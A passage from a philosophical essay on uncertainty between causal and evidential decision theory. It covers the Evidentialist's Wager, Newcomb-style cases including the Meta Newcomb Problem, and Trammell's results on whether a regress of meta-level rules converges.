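Many people are somewhere in between. If a distant life matters a thousandth as much to someone as a life nearby, she needs about a thousand times as many correlated people, or roughly a million, which still isn't many by Bostrom's standards. It makes more difference if her concern keeps shrinking with distance. Suppose each further person counts for 1% less than the one before. Then even infinitely many people count for no more than 99 at full weight, and at a correlation of 1% they can at most roughly double the stakes for EDT, to 17.5 lives. This lowers the threshold from 10% to no less than about 5%. MacAskill and colleagues accept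 that the Wager fails if concern fades this steeply, but they don't consider theories that discount by distance to be leading ethical theories.

### Does it work for functional decision theory?

The Wager also applies to people who are unsure between CDT and functional decision theory. It requires only that the rival theory sometimes disagree with CDT and, in some of those cases, take account of non-causal links between people's decisions. Functional decision theory relies on a link that Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call subjunctive dependence. If several people implement the same decision function, its output settles what they all do, so the theory gives full weight to what exact copies of the chooser do. With a credence of 1% in functional decision theory and 99% in CDT, eleven copies facing Moral Newcomb are enough to favor one-boxing.

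How functional decision theory treats people who are merely similar to the chooser is less clear. A stranger might be slightly more likely to one-box if the chooser does because they read the same books. EDT treats that as evidence like any other, but the stranger may not be implementing the same function. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that the theory also needs an account of what would be the case if something impossible were true, such as a function giving an output that it doesn't give. The theory's inventors admit that they lack a satisfactory one. So the calculation with 1,025 weakly correlated people doesn't simply carry over from EDT.

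### People who choose the opposite

Some people may be anti-correlated with the chooser, or less likely to one-box if she does. In Moral Newcomb, each person whose probability of one-boxing falls by a percentage point cancels one whose probability rises by the same amount. If anti-correlated people outnumber correlated ones by 100, the stakes for EDT fall to zero. If they outnumber them by more, EDT itself recommends two-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues don't count this as a counterexample, since an altruist who two-boxes would still be following EDT. It would be odd for evidentialists to claim this as support, however, because CDT gives the same advice.

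They think that correlated people are far more common, and Wilkinson explains their reason more fully. Everyone knows people with similar preferences and ways of reasoning. These people often choose differently, but that doesn't make them anti-correlated. A friend who would two-box whatever she does provides no evidence either way. To be anti-correlated, he would have to be *more* likely to two-box because she one-boxes, and few people know anyone like that. Unless she has reason to think the people she knows are unusual, she should expect the same of strangers.

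### People who want the opposite

This kind of induction helps less with people who reason as she does but have opposed values, like the twin in Evil Twin who gives his winnings to an anti-charity. Ways of reasoning that work well tend to survive, which puts some pressure on agents everywhere to think alike, but it isn't obvious that any similar pressure leads them to share values. If her one-boxing is evidence that her allies and her enemies both succeed, the two effects might cancel out.

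MacAskill and colleagues reply that with so many people involved, it would be a striking coincidence if the effects of their choices nearly cancelled out. EDT strongly favors one-boxing if allies are more numerous and two-boxing if enemies are, so either way more is at stake under EDT than under CDT.

This reply confuses the actual numbers with what the chooser can expect. Suppose she is certain that the numbers are unequal. She thinks it equally likely that allies outnumber enemies by a million and that enemies outnumber allies by a million, and that one enemy's success does as much harm as one ally's success does good. At a correlation of 1%, the advantage of one-boxing under EDT is:

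0.5 × 8.8 × (1 + 10,000) + 0.5 × 8.8 × (1 − 10,000) = 8.8 lives

That is what it would be if she were alone in the universe. She knows the coincidence hasn't happened, but not knowing which side is larger has the same effect on her decision. She would then need about 10% credence in EDT to justify one-boxing, as a selfish person would.

The objection works only if her uncertainty is almost perfectly balanced. If she thinks it 51% likely that her allies are the larger group, the advantage of one-boxing rises to about 1,770 lives. With a 1% credence in EDT, she needs to be just over 50.05% confident of this. She has some reasons to lean that way. She is herself an example of someone who reasons as she does and has her values, and she may know of no example of the reverse. Evolved creatures probably tend to prefer happiness to suffering, even if they share no taste in colors. Values and ways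 of reasoning may also be somewhat correlated.

Also, values that differ are usually not opposed. Someone who one-boxes to win a supply of paint neither helps nor hurts the chooser's cause. Digital minds might have values that seem bizarre to her, but they would cancel out her allies only if they wanted the people she is trying to save to die. Extortionists could have a motive to create such minds, but that hardly shows that these minds will be in the majority.

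A more ambitious argument is that a perfect balance couldn't last. Suppose the chooser and all her allies and enemies start out undecided about which group is larger, and then investigate. If 60% are allies, she learns that people with her values are the majority, while her enemies learn that people with their values are the minority. She and her enemies now have different evidence, so their choices may no longer be correlated with hers. If so, the only people whose choices still correlate with hers are those who learned what she did, and they share her values, so she should one-box. By the same reasoning, her enemies should one-box too, because their choices are now correlated only with each other's.

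If this is right, even slight evidence about which group is larger restores the Wager. But the argument assumes that a difference in evidence breaks the correlation completely, when it might only weaken it. The objection assumed that the chooser and her enemies were correlated despite their opposed values, and it is hard to see why different evidence about the groups' sizes would end that correlation. The ordinary reasons for expecting more allies than enemies are a better defence, but they make the Wager depend on a judgement about distant minds that nobody is in a good position to make.

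### What if the universe is infinite?

Several leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many exact copies of each of us. This creates a problem for EDT, even though it sounds like the ideal case for the Wager. If the chooser takes one box, infinitely many copies probably save ten lives each, and if she takes both, infinitely many probably save one life each. Both totals are infinite and, in standard arithmetic, equal, so EDT seems to be indifferent between the two choices.

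MacAskill and colleagues turn to a principle they call Expected Catching Up, which Frank Arntzenius adapted from work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. It uses a series of regions of space and time, centred on the chooser, that grow without limit. One act is better than another if every region beyond some size has a higher expected value given the first act than given the second. Under this principle, EDT favors one-boxing as long as correlated people outnumber anti-correlated ones in every large enough region.

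To apply MDT, the chooser calculates MEV within each region. As the regions grow, they include more correlated people, so the stakes for EDT increase without limit. The stakes for CDT stay at one life, because her choice causes no more in a large region than in a small one. One-boxing therefore has the higher MEV in every region above a certain size.

This also makes the exchange rate between the theories irrelevant. Suppose the shared scale is wrong, and a life counts for 1,000 times as much under CDT as under EDT. With a credence of 1% in EDT, a region has to contain more than 1,124,900 weakly correlated people, instead of 1,025, for the rule to favor one-boxing. In an infinite universe, some region contains that many. The same holds for any finite exchange rate, for any credence in EDT above zero, and for more cautious rules that require the stakes to be some fixed number of times higher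 before a less credible theory can determine the choice.

Even if the chooser gives only a small probability to the universe being infinite, the expected number of correlated people grows without limit as the regions get larger.

Expected Catching Up conflicts with Pareto, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge is a serious problem. Pareto is the principle that if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first, then the first is at least as good. Suppose that every large region contains two people saved by correlated agents for each person saved by an anti-correlated one. There are infinitely many of both, so we can rearrange them until every large region has the opposite ratio, just as we can list the whole numbers with two odd numbers for each even one or two even numbers for each odd one. The people and their welfare are unchanged, so Pareto implies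 that the rearranged worlds are exactly as good as the originals. Moving people around therefore shouldn't affect what the chooser ought to do, but Expected Catching Up now favors two-boxing.

Giving up Pareto might be excusable, because the principle causes problems of its own. MacAskill and colleagues cite Amanda Askell's proof that Pareto and some other plausible assumptions make a great many infinite worlds incomparable. They therefore conclude only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the Wager. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) also find that two attractive principles conflict in infinite worlds. One is a Pareto principle, on which whatever is better for everyone is better overall, and the other is that an option sure to turn out better is better.

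But Expected Catching Up seems to violate both kinds of principle. *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a new energy source that would benefit a limited number of people and then harm everyone who lives afterwards, forever. The longer it takes to get working, the more people it benefits. The first person has a 50% chance of gaining 2 and otherwise loses nothing, so her expected gain is 1. The next two people each have a 50% chance of losing 0.5 and a 25% chance of gaining 2, for an expected gain of 0.25. Every later person also has a positive expected gain. So the expected total is positive in every region, and Expected Catching Up recommends using the energy source. But however long the delay, the benefit is finite and the harm is infinite, so the principle recommends an option that is certain to make the world worse.

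The Wager may not need this principle. If the chooser's copies are certain to do what she does, Wilkinson's argument about risk implies that one-boxing is certain to produce the better world, judging by regions that grow from any starting point and not only from her own location. EDT then prefers one-boxing, but the value of a world still depends on where people are, which conflicts with Pareto. Combining EDT's infinite stakes with CDT's finite ones requires a further method, and MacAskill and colleagues mention hyperreal numbers as an alternative. These include infinitely large numbers that can be multiplied by ordinary probabilities. One per cent of an infinite number of lives is still infinite, so it outweighs 99% of one life. *Evaluating the Infinite* develops a technique for assigning hyperreal values to infinite sums and uses it to compare infinite worlds. With any of these methods,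 the size of the credence in EDT makes no difference, because the number of correlated people is infinite.

### A reason to follow EDT, or to distrust the rule?

Few responses to the Wager have been published. The most developed work on its central premise is Wilkinson's, which derives a second surprising result from it. Suppose someone can either save one person for certain or spin a roulette wheel that has a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The expected number saved is slightly higher with the wheel, but a cautious person would save the one. If she accepts EDT, though, she has to consider everyone whose choice resembles hers. Over enough spins, the average number saved per spin is almost sure to be close to 38/37, so the wheel is almost sure to save more people in total. Someone with the risk function p² would prefer the wheel once there were roughly 17,000 spins. With infinitely many spins,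 the wheel is certain to save more, so her attitude to risk makes no difference.

Wilkinson concludes that evidentialists must be risk-neutral in moral choices, and adds that anyone who finds this absurd has an argument against EDT. Such an argument makes very little difference to a follower of MDT. If it persuades her to cut her credence in EDT from 1% to 0.001%, the Wager needs about a thousand times as many correlated people, or no more than before if the universe is infinite. She can avoid the Wager's conclusion only if she is certain that EDT and every similar theory is false, and the expert disagreement that motivates the Wager rules out that certainty.

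A welcome consequence of the Wager is that taking other people into account can remove some of EDT's most embarrassing advice, at least for altruists. In XOR Blackmail, EDT recommends paying $1,000 to a predictor because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But an altruist's payment is also evidence that other homeowners would pay. If one house in ten has termites, people who would pay lose $900 more on average than people who would refuse. If her paying raises the probability that each of the others would pay by one percentage point, EDT counts an expected loss of $9 for each of them. Paying has an advantage of $999,000 for her own house under EDT, so EDT recommends refusing if there are more than 111,000 such homeowners and she cares about their money as much as her own.

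Whether to accept the Wager depends a good deal on the version. With a credence of 1% in EDT and a few thousand correlated people, the chooser gives up one life under a theory she strongly favors to save a hundred or more under one she can't dismiss. Someone who thinks that people should hedge at all has little reason to object. MacAskill and colleagues admit that it is odd for beliefs about people in the distant future to affect whether she takes a box in front of her, but EDT always made distant evidence relevant.

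The infinite version is harder to accept, because it implies that a person who is 99.9999% sure of CDT should act as an evidentialist would, just as a person who is 50% sure should. MDT is supposed to weight theories by their credibility, but here the weights don't affect the choice. This is the problem of fanaticism again, though it no longer requires a mugger's promise or an exotic prize. On some leading cosmological theories, it would arise whenever an altruist faced a choice on which EDT and CDT disagreed.

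That is a reason to distrust MEV, but any rule that lets high enough stakes override credence gives the same result, and so do many ways of applying expected value to ordinary uncertainty in an infinite universe. A person could limit how much the stakes count, or ignore them and follow My Favourite Theory, but both options have their own problems. MacAskill and colleagues defend only a conditional claim, that people who ought to hedge should generally do what EDT recommends. A causalist who is sure that she should take both boxes can accept this claim and conclude that she ought not to hedge.

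## Should the credences depend on the act being considered?

The MEV formula weights each theory by the credence a person has in it before she acts. An evidentialist might question this, because EDT already conditions the probabilities of outcomes on the act. If the person's choice were also evidence about which decision theory is correct, it would seem natural to condition her credences in the theories on that choice too.

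MacAskill therefore distinguishes two versions of MDT. Causal meta decision theory weights each theory by the probability that it would be correct if the agent performed the act. Her acts can't affect which decision theory is correct, so this probability is her ordinary credence in the theory, which gives the usual MEV formula.

Evidential meta decision theory uses her credence in the theory given that she performs the act:

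Evidential MEV(A) = the sum, over all decision theories D, of Cr(D given A) × V_D(A)

The two versions can differ only if the act is evidence about which decision theory is correct, and it hardly ever is. Even when it is, they often recommend the same option. In the earlier example of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing scored $549,000 for someone with a credence of 0.1 in EDT. Even if taking both boxes would completely convince her of CDT, two-boxing would score only $501,000 in the evidential version, and one-boxing would score at least $549,000.

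### The Meta Newcomb Problem

MacAskill constructed a case in which the two versions disagree. (It is unrelated to the puzzle that Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, describes, where a second predictor forecasts what the first will do.) Sophie faces a Newcomb problem in which the boxes contain wishes that save lives. The outcomes, in millions of lives, are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
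| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | 2 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 3 | 1 |

Sophie is almost certain that the opaque box is full, but given that she takes both boxes, she is almost certain that it is empty. One-boxing is therefore worth about 2 under either theory, while two-boxing is worth about 1 under EDT and 3 under CDT. The stakes are equal under the two theories, and her credences are nearly equal, at 0.51 in EDT and 0.49 in CDT.

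She also believes that what typical people do in Newcomb problems, as opposed to what they say they would do, is very good evidence about which theory is correct, and she considers herself typical. Her credence in EDT will rise to 0.52 if she takes one box and fall to 0.40 if she takes both.

| | Causal version | Evidential version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 2 = 2 | 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 2 = 2 |
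| Take both boxes | 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2 |

So the causal version recommends one-boxing and the evidential version recommends two-boxing, the reverse of what CDT and EDT recommend.

Sophie's credences are slightly inconsistent. Her present credence in EDT should be an average of 0.52 and 0.40, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to take one box or both. That average is 0.51 only if she is about 92% confident that she will take one box. Since the predictor is so reliable, she should then be about 92% confident that the opaque box is full, rather than almost certain. Correcting this lowers CDT's values to about 1.83 and 2.83. One-boxing then scores 1.92 in both versions, while two-boxing scores 1.90 in the causal version and 2.10 in the evidential one, so the causal version still recommends one-boxing and the evidential version still recommends two-boxing.

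### Turning "Why ain'cha rich?" around

When MacAskill wrote his thesis, causalists had no convincing case in which people foreseeably do worse by following EDT. David Lewis had argued in 1981 that there couldn't be one. Sophie's problem is meant to supply a similar case for meta decision theory. If she follows the evidential version, she takes both boxes, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this, and she saves about one million people, compared with about two million if she follows the causal version. Because this is foreseeable, defenders of the evidential version can't use "Why ain'cha rich?" to show that it is better than the causal version.

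MacAskill thinks this makes it very plausible that the correct meta theory is causal. He adds that it would be odd if the correct meta theory were causal but the correct first-order theory were evidential, so the case also weakens, at least somewhat, the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT itself.

The example can deprive evidentialists of an argument, but it less clearly supports the causal version. Sophie does better with the causal version only because it makes her a one-boxer, and the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. Causalists dismiss that kind of success in the original problem, so they should dismiss it here too.

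### Why does the evidential version recommend two-boxing?

The evidential version updates Sophie's credences in the theories on her act but leaves CDT's values unchanged. CDT's value of 3 million for two-boxing relies on the opaque box being full, although the box is almost certainly empty given that she two-boxes. If we also update her credence about the box, two-boxing is worth 1 million under CDT, and its total is 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 1 = 1 million. One-boxing still scores 2 million, so the evidential version recommends one-boxing and the counterexample disappears.

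But this repair is too drastic. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, writes both theories' formulas in terms of the circumstances a person might be in, such as facing a full box. The formulas differ only in that EDT updates the probabilities of those circumstances on the act, so if we update them for CDT too, we get EDT's values. The evidential version would then agree with EDT in every case, even for someone with a credence of 0.99 in CDT, and there would be no hedging between the theories. To remain a form of MDT, it has to update the credences about the theories but not the credences about the boxes that it uses to calculate CDT's values.

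A milder change has better support. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, argues that when a person's beliefs about the facts and about the theories are connected, she should calculate each theory's values supposing that the theory is true. For Sophie, supposing that CDT is correct makes it slightly more likely that she will two-box, which lowers her credence that the opaque box is full from about 92% to 90%. The evidential version still favors two-boxing, by 2.08 to 1.90.

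The example also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Subtract 3 from both of CDT's values, so that one-boxing is worth −1 and two-boxing is worth 0. CDT still recommends two-boxing by the same margin. The totals become:

| | Causal version | Evidential version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × (−1) = 0.53 | 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × (−1) = 0.56 |
| Take both boxes | 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.51 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.40 |

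The causal version still favors one-boxing by 0.02, but the evidential version has switched from two-boxing to one-boxing. In the evidential version, subtracting 3 lowers the value of each option by 3 times the credence in CDT conditional on choosing it, which is 0.48 × 3 = 1.44 for one-boxing and 0.60 × 3 = 1.80 for two-boxing. Subtracting more than about 1.67 changes this version's recommendation.

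The evidential version therefore works only if EDT and CDT share a zero point as well as a unit. In an appendix to the thesis chapter, MacAskill allows adding a separate constant to each theory's values even when their units are comparable. If that is allowed, the evidential version gives no definite recommendation in Sophie's case.

He could reply that both theories count lives, so saving nobody is worth zero on each. This is a natural choice if the theories share a value function, but the calculation is still strange. Two-boxing scores higher partly because it is evidence for CDT, the theory that assigns it a higher value, even though Sophie wants to save lives and CDT's being correct wouldn't save anyone.

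### Sophie's starting point

Even with a fixed zero point, Sophie's confidence that the opaque box is full can change what the evidential version recommends, because it raises or lowers the values CDT assigns to both acts.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and her credence in EDT would still be 0.52 after one-boxing and 0.40 after two-boxing. We vary only her initial confidence that she will take one box. That confidence determines both her present credence in EDT and her credence that the opaque box is full.

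| Initial confidence that she will one-box | Causal version | Evidential version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 83% | One box | Both boxes |
| Between 17% and 83% | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Below 17% | Both boxes | One box |

MacAskill's example is in the top row. In the bottom row, followers of the evidential version save two million people and followers of the causal version save one million, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument favors the evidential version. If the agent starts out 10% confident that she will one-box, for instance, one-boxing beats two-boxing by 1.14 to 1.12 in the evidential version and loses by 0.94 to 1.12 in the causal version.

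It is also strange for a follower of the evidential version to be 92% confident that she will one-box when the rule recommends two-boxing. If she comes to expect to follow the rule, that confidence will fall, and once it drops below 17% the recommendation changes. Like Paul with his button, she may end up undecided.

### How much does this matter for EDT?

EDT itself does well in Sophie's problem. Someone certain of EDT takes one box and saves two million people, while someone certain of CDT takes both and saves one million. The case counts against EDT only if MacAskill is right that it would be odd to be a causalist about the meta theory and an evidentialist about the first-order theory.

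An evidentialist can explain why it isn't odd to use evidential probabilities for the outcomes she cares about but her ordinary credences for the decision theories. She cares whether her choice indicates a full box because a full box saves lives, but she has no similar reason to hope that a particular theory is correct.

Accepting the causal version doesn't commit someone to acting like a causalist. MacAskill and colleagues argue that altruists should usually follow EDT, and the causal version is enough for their argument. They mention both versions without choosing between them, but the formula they use in the infinite case weights the theories by ordinary credences.

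### Later cases against EDT

No one seems to have published a reply to the Meta Newcomb Problem. But philosophers have proposed cases of the kind MacAskill thought causalists lacked, in which followers of EDT itself do worse.

In Wells's case, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. A person must take the box, but can choose whether to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems pointless. A reliable predictor has forecast whether she will pay and set a light:

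- If the box contains the check and the predictor expected her not to pay, the light is on.
- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expected her to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, a coin toss determines whether it is on.

Before choosing, she must either look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If she sees that the light is on, paying for the box is conclusive evidence that it contains the check, so under EDT paying is worth $3,000 and taking it for free is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free is conclusive evidence that it contains the invoice, which means a loss of $4,000, while paying has an expected loss of about $3,667. So EDT recommends paying for the box whether the light is on or off. But before looking, she would rather take it for free. If she expects to follow EDT later, she pays the $2,000 to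 avoid looking and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

Wells thinks this is a fair comparison, unlike the one in Newcomb's problem, because a coin toss gives everyone the same chance of the check. Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, argues that the example could describe four different decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the two people aren't in equivalent positions at the first stage, because each expects to follow her own theory later. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations about what is in front of them, so if that makes a comparison unfair, evidentialists lose their original argument too.

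Weatherson offers another case, designed to avoid Ahmed's complaint. The chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A predictor who hasn't seen the coin, but has foreseen what she would announce after each result, then guesses how it landed. Her payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
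| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce "up". After tails, EDT recommends "down". If the predictor foresaw this, it will guess tails and she will get 44. If she always announced "up", it would have to guess at random, and she would average 34 after tails. But following EDT also reveals the coin when it lands heads, so she gets only 40 then and averages 42 overall. J. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" both times, so the predictor has to guess at random and she averages 127 overall.

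Most of the difference comes from the payoff of 400. The two theories disagree only after tails, when that payoff is irrelevant to what she should do. If it were below 60, followers of EDT would do better on average, though neither theory's advice would change as long as the payoff stayed above zero. Weatherson uses the case to argue that evidentialists can't rely on "Why ain'cha rich?", not to refute EDT. His reason is that for almost any two theories there are cases in which each does better than the other. Sophie's problem fits this pattern, since changing her initial confidence reverses which version of MDT saves more people.

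## What if one is also uncertain about the meta theory?

The modesty that leads someone to MDT also gives her a reason to doubt it, because philosophers disagree about how to act under uncertainty between decision theories, just as they disagree about CDT and EDT. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT, and is unsure whether to follow MDT or My Favourite Theory. In the standard Newcomb's problem, MDT recommends taking one box and My Favourite Theory recommends taking both. She would also have doubts about any rule for choosing between them, and about any rule for dealing with those doubts.

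CDT and EDT can be called level 1 theories. MDT and My Favourite Theory are at level 2 because they deal with uncertainty about level 1. Level 3 rules deal with uncertainty about level 2, and so on without end.

Van Capelleveen argues that human limits don't stop the regress, even though nobody can think about infinitely many levels one at a time. A person can restate a rule like My Favourite Theory for any level, as the rule of following whichever rule she finds most credible at the level below. If she doubts it at level 2 and knows that she can restate it, she can't reasonably be certain of it at level 50.

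### Is it arbitrary to stop at level 2?

The regress raises two objections. One is that MDT is arbitrary, because it accounts for uncertainty about level 1 but not level 2. The other is that someone who keeps going up the levels never reaches any advice. These objections are distinct, because a rule that stopped at level 2 for no good reason would still give advice, while one that accounted for every level might not.

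In The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli describes a conversation in which Tim tells someone who is unsure about morality to follow a certain meta rule. She comes back and says she is unsure about the meta rule too. If Tim repeats his advice and ends the conversation, it is unclear why he didn't do that when she first asked about morality. If he offers a rule for the next level up, it may conflict with his earlier advice.

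MacAskill regards the charge of arbitrariness as the biggest objection to meta decision theory. He answers that it would count equally against CDT and EDT, which take account of a person's uncertainty about the world but not about decision theories. The only stopping point that isn't arbitrary in this sense is to ignore all her uncertainty and say that she ought to do whatever is in fact best, which would mean giving up decision theory altogether.

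This is a good answer to someone who accepts CDT and complains only that MDT stops too soon. It is weaker against externalists like Weatherson, who have a principled reason to take account of uncertainty about the facts but not uncertainty about norms.

MacAskill also argues that a person can stop moving up levels once all the theories she takes seriously at some level agree. Someone unsure only between the causal and evidential versions of MDT will rarely find a case where they disagree, and when they agree, she knows what she ought to do. But those two versions are unusually similar. MDT and My Favourite Theory disagree in the standard Newcomb's problem, and going up a level may not resolve the disagreement.

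### An example that never settles

MacAskill gives an example in which it never does. An agent has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule and 5/23 in a risk-averse one, at every level from 2 upwards. The risk-neutral rule says to maximise the expected value of an option, given the values that the theories one level down assign to it. The risk-averse rule says to take the difference between the option and the worst available option according to each of those theories, and maximise the expected square root of that difference. At level 2, the rules value options A and B as follows:

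| | Risk-neutral rule (credence 18/23) | Risk-averse rule (credence 5/23) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |

At level 3, the risk-neutral rule gives A a value of 18/23 × 1 = 18/23 and B 5/23 × 4 = 20/23, so it favors B by 2/23. The risk-averse rule gives A 18/23 × √1 = 18/23 and B 5/23 × √4 = 10/23, so it favors A by 8/23. Each rule now ranks the two options in the opposite order from level 2.

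The gap is also four times as large under the risk-averse rule, as it was at level 2. MacAskill then rescales the values, setting each rule's worse option to 0 and multiplying both rules' values by the same number:

| | Risk-neutral rule (credence 18/23) | Risk-averse rule (credence 5/23) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

This is the level-2 table with A and B exchanged. The same calculation at level 4 exchanges them again, and the recommendations alternate forever.

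MacAskill concludes that in such a case there is no fact about which option is most rational, though there may still be facts about what the agent ought not to do. He doesn't find this very troubling. Many philosophers already accept that some values are incommensurable, and some gambles have no well-defined expected value. People with limited knowledge should expect to be in this position occasionally.

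### When do the levels converge?

Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that the levels must converge under certain conditions. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney calls this the most promising argument for convergence, though he doubts that it solves the problem in general.

Trammell puts the values from every level on one scale. The value a level-1 theory assigns to an option is what the option would be worth to someone who had the agent's beliefs about the world and knew that the theory was correct. The value a level-2 rule assigns to it is what it would be worth to someone who had the agent's credences about level 1 and knew that the rule was correct, and higher levels work the same way. Since all these values measure how much the option is worth to the agent, she can compare them across theories and levels.

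The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent has finitely many options and gives positive credence to finitely many states of the world and finitely many theories.
- Values are real numbers on a cardinal scale, so the sizes of differences are meaningful. Nothing has lexical priority, meaning that no consideration outweighs every possible amount of another.
- Each theory is complete. It gives every option a value, whatever finite set of values and credences it receives from the level below.
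- Each theory is continuous. Slight changes in the values one level down produce only slight changes in its own values.
- The Dominance Principle is true. If every theory at some level values an option at x or more, and at least one values it at more than x, then it is worth more than x. The same holds with "less" in place of "more".
- The Analog Principle is true. The correct theory is the same at every level.

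If these conditions hold, each option has a well-defined value, even though the agent isn't certain of any particular theory at any level.

The argument that the values converge relies mainly on the Dominance Principle, which implies that when theories disagree about an option's value, the true value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest. Theories one level up must therefore give values inside that range, so their own range is narrower. At each further level the lowest value rises and the highest falls, so each approaches a limit. Continuity ensures that the two limits are the same. If they differed, applying the theories to the limiting values would narrow the range by some definite amount. Applying them to values close enough to the limits would give almost the same result, so the range at some level would be narrower than its limit, which is impossible.

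Trammell sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT and assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. But he says the result extends to other uncertainty about norms if the theories' values are on one scale. If EDT and CDT share a value function, their values can serve as the starting point, and the conditions then apply from level 2 upwards.

Suppose the chooser in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.15% in EDT and is certain that the opaque box is empty. At each level from 2 upwards, she divides her credence equally between a neutral rule and a cautious one. The neutral rule at level 2 is MDT. The cautious rule values an option by averaging two values, the one the neutral rule gives it and the lowest one that any theory at the level below gives it.

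| Level | One box, neutral rule | One box, cautious rule | Both boxes, neutral rule | Both boxes, cautious rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $1,485 | $743 | $1,015 | $1,008 |
| 3 | $1,114 | $928 | $1,011 | $1,009 |
| 4 | $1,021 | $975 | $1,010 | $1,010 |
| 5 | $998 | $986 | $1,010 | $1,010 |

The values approach $990 for one-boxing and $1,010 for two-boxing. The neutral rule favors one-boxing up to level 4, but from level 5 both rules favor two-boxing. Her doubts about MDT therefore change what she should do, though they raise the credence in EDT needed to favor one-boxing only from about 0.10% to about 0.153%.

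Theories may disagree at every finite level. In an example of Trammell's, an agent divides her credence equally between expected utility theory and a cautious theory of the same kind. She can choose 1/3 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of 1 or 0. The two theories value the gamble at 0.5 and 0.25 at level 1, 0.375 and 0.3125 at level 2, and about 0.344 and 0.328 at level 3. Both values approach 1/3, so the options are equally good. But at every finite level, expected utility theory favors the gamble and the cautious theory favors the sure thing. The agent would never find agreement by working through the levels one at a time, though she could prove mathematically that the options are tied.

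### What goes wrong in the oscillating example?

MacAskill's example violates the single-scale requirement. To make the pattern repeat, he shifts each rule's values separately at every level so that the rule's worse option is worth 0. Trammell allows changes of scale only if they apply to all the values in the problem together.

Without the separate shifts, the square-root rule at level 4 of the example values A outside the range that level 3 allows. Both rules at level 3 value A at 18/23, or about 0.78, so that is A's value on Trammell's scale. At level 4, however, the square-root rule values A at about 0.13.

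The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. An option with a 5/23 chance of being worth 4, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of 20/23 and an expected square root of 10/23, so the rule values it less than a risk-neutral rule does. If we measure value in units four times as large, the 4 becomes 1, both figures are 5/23, and the two rules value the option equally. Trammell calls the rule incoherent as stated.

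We can replace it with the cautious rule from the Newcomb example and keep MacAskill's other numbers. At level 3, the neutral rule then favors B by 0.87 to 0.78, and the cautious rule favors B by 0.43 to 0.39. Both rules also favor B at every higher level, and the values approach 0.71 for B and 0.64 for A. This shows that risk aversion alone doesn't cause an oscillation, though it doesn't rule one out.

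### Beyond the finite levels

If some theories aren't continuous, or different theories are correct at different levels, the range may stop shrinking before it reaches a single value. An option's lowest value might approach 0.4 and its highest 0.6. Valuing the option at the midpoint, 0.5, would introduce another rule that the agent might doubt, and she would need a new level, above all the finite ones, to deal with that doubt.

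Trammell therefore extends the hierarchy using the transfinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. A rule at one of these levels can use the values from every level below it. His second theorem drops both continuity and the Analog Principle. It requires only that the agent accepts the Dominance Principle and has credence in finitely many theories at each level, all complete. Whenever a gap remains, the next level narrows it. A gap between real numbers can shrink only countably many times, but there are uncountably many levels, so the gap must eventually close.

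This result describes what an agent's credences imply, but nobody could use it to deliberate. It also doesn't help with theories that rule out compromise.

### Rules that refuse to compromise

Maximin violates the Dominance Principle because it values an option at its lowest possible value rather than above it. Trammell calls such theories stubborn and shows that even a small credence in one can eventually determine the choice. Suppose a risky option has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, while the alternative is certain to be worth 0.0001. At every level, the agent has credence 0.99 in maximising expected value and 0.01 in maximin. Maximin always values the risky option at 0, so the option's expected value is multiplied by 0.99 at each new level. By level 917 it is below 0.0001, and both theories rank the nearly worthless alternative higher.

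If she also has credence in maximax, which values an option at its highest possible value, the range never shrinks. But Trammell points out that the range will still shrink to a point as long as levels where every theory compromises keep recurring, even if theories that don't compromise dominate the levels between them.

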